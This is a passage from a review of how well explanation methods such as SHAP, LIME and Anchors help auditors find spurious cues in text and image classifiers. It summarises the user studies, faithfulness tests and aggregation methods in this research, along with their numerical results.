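### Exact on a probe, weak on the network beneath

The difference between association and reliance also matters inside a language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal state as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their *linear probe*, a logistic regression that predicts a review's sentiment from those features, was 76.1% accurate.

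SHAP explains such a probe exactly, so its explanation would be perfect on a check against known weights. The importance of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, its weight times the difference between its value and its average in a background sample.

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these importances with the features' effects in GPT-2. They increased one feature at a time (*steering*) and measured how much more likely this made "wonderful" as the next word, relative to "awful". Over 116 features, the rank correlation between SHAP's importance and the size of the effect was only 0.256. For the direction of the effect, it was −0.054, practically zero.

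The explanation was faithful to the probe, but the probe was a poor guide to the network. A probe learns which features correlate with the labels, whether or not GPT-2 uses them to choose its next word. Switching to a small nonlinear neural probe hardly helped, giving a correlation of 0.279. An auditor who trains a linear model on a network's internal features can therefore explain that model exactly and still be wrong about the network. LIME avoids this mistake because it fits its linear model to the outputs of the classifier being audited.

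The two main correlations put SHAP at a slight disadvantage because they use its average over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe, that average is the weight times the difference between a feature's mean in those reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of the difference is largely due to chance. This may be why the probe's plain weights predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410.

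Explanations of single reviews do not have this problem, and they are closer to what LIME and Anchors produce. For these, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off instead of increasing them. Among the features active in a review, the average correlation was still weak, at 0.202 for the size of the effect and 0.144 for its direction. The measure may explain part of this weakness, because when the researchers deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction only 77% of the time.

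Results from different explainers of the neural probe correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with GPT-2's behaviour. An auditor should therefore not count similar results from several explainers as confirmation.

### Predicting which model will do better on new data

If explanations reveal spurious cues, they should help to predict which models will fail on texts where those cues are misleading. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested this with pairs of models and ten labelled examples of such texts. They combined the importance scores of words related to a suspected cue, and preferred the model that seemed to rely on the cue less. The obvious alternative is to prefer the model that gets more of the ten examples right.

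The first test compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of the new data. The table shows how often each method picked the better model of a pair. In the artificial sentences, the word "the" was a misleading cue. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that differ mainly in word order, so a model that relies on word overlap wrongly labels them as paraphrases.

| New data | Explainer | Accuracy on ten examples | Importance scores |
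|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences, three versions | LIME | 89.9–94.5% | 92.8–94.9% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a sequence of words from the premise | SHAP | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a clause of the premise | SHAP | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| PAWS | SHAP | 88.7% | 91.4% |

The importance scores contain information about how the models generalise, and LIME did better than SHAP on the artificial sentences. But the gains over counting correct answers are small, and they depend on knowing the cue, because Singhal and colleagues chose the relevant words for each dataset. General-purpose combinations of scores did much worse. For instance, the difference between the highest scores in the two sentences picked the better model 50.6% to 69.2% of the time on HANS and PAWS.

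The method that worked for the sequence cue in HANS compared the shared words' scores in the premise with their scores in the hypothesis. Someone who already suspects overlap and knows what to calculate can therefore find it from importance scores, but no single highlighted word would reveal it.

The method became unreliable when the two models had different architectures. On PAWS, the same comparison of shared words identified the better model 99.6% of the time for two pairs and never for two others. Drawing another ten examples did not reveal the error, because the scores ranked the same wrong model first every time. An auditor could more safely use such scores to compare versions of one model, for example before and after an attempt to remove a cue.

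## Whether people find a cue they were not told about

The user studies in the LIME and Anchors papers are encouraging, but none of them asked people to find an unknown cue in a neural language model. The most direct test of unknown cues used images, and people who didn't know what to look for never clearly rejected the flawed model, whichever explanation they saw. Rare cues in text are also hard to find, because they will probably be absent from the few dozen texts whose explanations an auditor has time to read.

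### Snow and message headers

For their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

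The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. Nobody had told them about the snow, so the study did test whether people could find an unknown cue. But the test was easy, since almost half of the students had guessed the cue without an explanation. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and it couldn't measure false alarms because nobody saw explanations of a sound classifier.

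Two further experiments used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the original classifier with one trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on the ordinary test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw explanations of at most six posts, with at most six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. With 100 workers per setting, most chose correctly with either LIME or a greedy explainer, but more did so with LIME.

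In the other experiment, workers improved the original classifier by deleting words. Ten of them read ten explanations each and marked words that seemed irrelevant to the subject. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked, and showed each new version to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. When the posts were well chosen, workers removed about 200 words over the three rounds leading to each final classifier, and the final classifiers did much better on the web pages, which no worker had seen. The three rounds took about 11 minutes of work per final classifier.

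This is the best evidence that people can use LIME to find cues in text that nobody has pointed out to them. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data, without explanations, and didn't notice the problem. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025), which is about detecting anxiety from children's medical notes, still cites the example in support of using LIME.

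However, the cue was unusually easy to find. "Posting" was common, 99% of the training posts containing it were about atheism, and it obviously has nothing to do with religion. The classifier was a support vector machine that received only the words of a post, not their order. Although nonlinear, it was much closer to the models in known-weight checks than to a language model.

### Predicting a model's answers

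In the user study in the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers on new inputs, not to find a cue they had not been told about. Two of the models used tables, one to predict people's income and the other to predict whether released prisoners would be arrested again. The third was a neural network that answered questions about a picture, and the students worked with two pictures. Students could say "I don't know", so the researchers reported both how often they made a prediction and how often those predictions were right.

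| Right answers / attempted answers (%) | Income | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |

Students with an anchor were rarely wrong, because they could tell when the rule didn't apply, but they made far fewer predictions. Multiplying the percentage of inputs students attempted by the percentage of those they got right gives the approximate share of all inputs they predicted correctly. For income, this share was 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor, and it was higher with LIME on the other three tasks too. An anchor let students reliably predict a small part of the model's behaviour, but an auditor is worried about the rest.

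One anchor in the paper shows that, for a picture of a dog, the word "What" was enough to make the network answer "dog", even to "What floor is featured in this picture?" Anchors can therefore reveal an absurd cue in a neural network that processes language. But the researchers spotted this one themselves and didn't ask the students in their study to look for such cues.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that letting people skip inputs favours explanations that apply to very few cases. They also point out that people can often predict an accurate model's output just by guessing the true label. In their own study, they required 32 undergraduates to answer for every input and balanced the examples between correct and incorrect model predictions. One of the models was a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews.

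On these sentences, the students predicted 62.67% of the outputs correctly before seeing any explanations. Accuracy rose by 0.99 percentage points with LIME and by 1.71 with Anchors, and neither gain was statistically significant. The margins of error were more than nine points either way, so the study can't rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss. On a table of income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points (p = 0.014), so success on tables is weak evidence of success on text. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. This is consistent with the study of machine-text detectors, where students liked LIME best but predicted less accurately after using it.

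### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the auditor's problem directly. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They added each cue only to training images of one class.

They then verified which models relied on a cue. They took images that a model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. A model counted as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. For methods that highlight parts of an image, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity to answer three questions:

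- **Known cue:** does the flawed model's explanation of an image with the cue highlight the cue?
- **Unknown cue:** do the flawed and clean models' explanations look alike on ordinary images? If so, nothing would alert an auditor who has only such images.
- **False alarm:** do the two models' explanations look alike on images with the cue? If so, the clean model may appear to rely on it too.

Four gradient-based methods usually highlighted the tag, with similarities to the correct explanation of 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays. For the blur, the similarities were only 0.13 to 0.21. The methods also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it.

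The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. On ordinary hand X-rays, the flawed and clean models' explanations had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues regard values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the explanations did differ. But explanations from two separately trained clean models might differ just as much, and an auditor with a single model has no second model to compare it with.

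The researchers therefore also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Some had been told about possible spurious cues and others had not. They saw no explanation or one of three kinds. SmoothGrad highlights pixels. TCAV, a "concept activation" method, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings:

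| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Clean model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who didn't know about the cue, and that only TCAV worked for those who did, provided the cue was visible. That is right if "worked" means that people rejected the flawed model. But SmoothGrad and TCAV made uninformed participants hesitate, since their median rating of the flawed model was 3 instead of 4, while the clean model's median rating was still 4. An auditor who responds to such doubts with further tests might still find the cue.

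All the data were images, and the researchers tested neither LIME nor Anchors. Some of the result must still apply to text, because LIME gives coefficients only to words in the text and an anchor consists of words from the text, so neither can show a cue word that none of the inspected texts contains. The problem with blur probably applies too, because sentence length and word overlap also leave nothing distinctive to highlight. False alarms are less of a concern for LIME, which never ranked an inactive decoy above the real code word in Delaunay's medical notes. People may also notice a stray word like "Posting" more easily than a bright patch on an X-ray, though nobody has measured this.

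No known study has given people LIME or Anchors explanations of a neural text classifier with a hidden cue and asked whether they would approve the classifier. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, describes a suitable design for tabular data. Each participant uses LIME or SHAP on both an intact dataset and one that the researchers have tampered with, and reports any errors in the data. With text, the same design would measure both missed cues and false alarms.

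### Information that people may not be able to see

Perhaps the explanations contain evidence of the cue but people fail to recognise it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two groups, using explanations of 70 models from each. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of the remaining 60 models, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

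The score comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from each group, the lowest average loss that any classifier can achieve, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{cue}}, P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' explanations. It is 0 if the groups produce the same explanations equally often and 1 if they never produce the same one. Real classifiers often fell well short of this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

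Integrated Gradients, which highlights pixels, scored 0.72 to 0.83 on simple flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on pictures of three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it scored at least 0.98 even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing suspicious in the explanations. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, the measure for unknown cues was nearly the same for an ideal highlighter (0.991) as for random noise (0.996).

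This is good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown cue, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find one. The classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly that cue, so the cue was unknown only in the sense that some images lacked it. An auditor normally has one model and no such collection. The scores also don't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a model that relies on a tag. The classifier may also have responded to other side effects of changing the training images, not to the models' reliance on the cue.

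*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to do Hase and Bansal's prediction task on tables. With LIME explanations and 16 training examples, the program was 94.2% accurate, compared with 81.9% for people. Without explanations, it was also more accurate, at 82.3% compared with 70.7%. LIME therefore improved accuracy by similar amounts, 11.9 percentage points for the program and 11.2 for people, so the program's higher accuracy with LIME is not evidence that people used the explanations poorly.

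Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend measuring separately how much a decision could improve with the available information and how much it does improve when people see an explanation. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, in which explanations brought no significant improvement. They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. The proof doesn't show that explanations are useless for audits, because it assumes that the model is fixed and the uncertainty is about something else, such as a patient's illness. An auditor is uncertain about the model itself, and LIME queries it thousands of times, which can reveal things that a single prediction cannot.

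### Which texts to read

An auditor who wants to judge a whole model has to choose which explanations to read. A random sample can easily miss a rare cue, such as "gay" in the toxicity data. If a cue occurs in 1% of texts, the chance that 50 random texts all lack it is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, and the auditor would have to read 299 texts to bring this chance below 5%. Making the explainer more faithful barely helps. Compared with an explainer that always highlights the cue, one that misses it in a tenth of the texts containing it raises the chance that the auditor never sees it highlighted only from 0.61 to 0.64. The auditor's attention matters more. If the explainer highlights the cue in half of the texts containing it, and the auditor recognises it in half of those, the auditor needs about 1,200 texts for a 95% chance of noticing it.

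Adebayo and colleagues advise users of highlighting methods to explain inputs that contain the suspected cue, and to explain the class that the cue favours. In their automated search, Ravuru and Srivastava select only training texts that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one it favours, before they make any counterfactual edits. A model that relies on negation words, for example, should predict "contradiction" unusually often for hypotheses that contain "not" but are entailed. These are also the texts in which Anchors is most likely to reveal a cue. Both ways of choosing texts require a candidate cue, so they can't replace random reading when the auditor doesn't suspect one.

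An auditor who has no candidate cue can look at the model's errors. Suppose that the label contradicts the cue in a tenth of the texts that contain it, and that the model gets all of these wrong. These errors make up 0.1% of all texts. If the model also makes errors on 1% of the other texts, about one error in 11 is due to the cue, and a random sample of 50 errors will almost certainly include some of them. If it makes errors on 5% of the other texts, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 37%. This method works best for an accurate model and requires correct labels. It fails if the label never contradicts the cue in the auditor's data.

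A computer can also explain every text and then choose which explanations a person should read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in the newsgroup experiments with a procedure they call *submodular pick*. It gives each word $j$ an overall importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's LIME coefficient in text $i$. It then adds texts one at a time, always choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet shown. Workers chose the better newsgroup classifier much more often with this selection than with random posts.

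The procedure still favours common words. If "Reelpost" has a coefficient of 0.3 in 100 of 10,000 reviews, its importance is $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. A word with a coefficient of 0.1 in 2,000 reviews has an importance of 14.1. Ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100 different words, so the tag may not be among them. The procedure also has to explain all 10,000 reviews first, which takes 50 million queries at LIME's default setting.

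### Adding up many explanations

An auditor can combine all the explanations into one list of words instead of choosing texts. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, studied how to do this for Anchors. They tested every occurrence of a word separately and counted how often the word alone was a valid anchor.

The obvious ways of ranking words fail in opposite directions. Ranking them by the number of times they are anchors favours frequent words that sometimes pass by chance. Ranking them by the share of their occurrences that are anchors favours words that occur only once. Mor and colleagues assume that some anchors are mistakes and estimate how typical a word is of the genuine ones. With their setting, which treats half of the anchors as mistakes, the score before a final smoothing step is

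$$2\,\frac{A^+_j}{\sum_k A^+_k} - \frac{A^-_j}{\sum_k A^-_k},$$

where $A^+_j$ and $A^-_j$ count the occurrences of word $j$ that are and are not anchors. Here is an invented collection of short reviews with 5,000 anchor occurrences and 200,000 others:

| Word | Occurrences | Anchors | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 | −0.019 |
| Reelpost | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
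| zeppelin | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |

Ranking words by anchor count puts "the" first, and ranking them by share puts "zeppelin" first. Only the new score puts the website's tag first. But if the tag occurred three times and was an anchor each time, its score would be 0.0012, and many ordinary words would probably rank above it. Mor and colleagues also drop words with fewer than five occurrences to save time, which would remove such a cue.

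Their results include some of the best evidence that Anchors can find unplanted cues in a neural language model. They trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to classify the sentiment of tweets about the coronavirus. "Hand" topped the list for positive tweets, apparently because of hand sanitiser. When the researchers added "I bought hand sanitizers" to every tweet not labelled positive, accuracy fell by 44%. Without the word "hand", the same sentence lowered it by only 2%. "Crisis" had a similar effect in the opposite direction, lowering accuracy by 62%, compared with 2% for "situation".

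These tests confirm that the model relies on the words, because they change the text and record the resulting prediction. But Mor and colleagues wrote the sentences themselves and reported only eight examples, so it is unclear how many of the top-ranked words would pass. They used texts of at most 200 characters and left multi-word cues to future work. The original Anchors software took almost two days to process 10,000 documents, but the researchers reduced this to minutes with little loss of quality.

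Accurate explanations of single predictions may still be an unreliable way to judge a model. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 explainer variants, not including LIME or Anchors, on BERT, Qwen3 and other language models that detect hate speech. For each prediction, they replaced the words that identified a social group with those for another group and measured the change in probability. The best explainers gave the original words higher scores when the change was larger, so they could flag biased predictions. The same explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.
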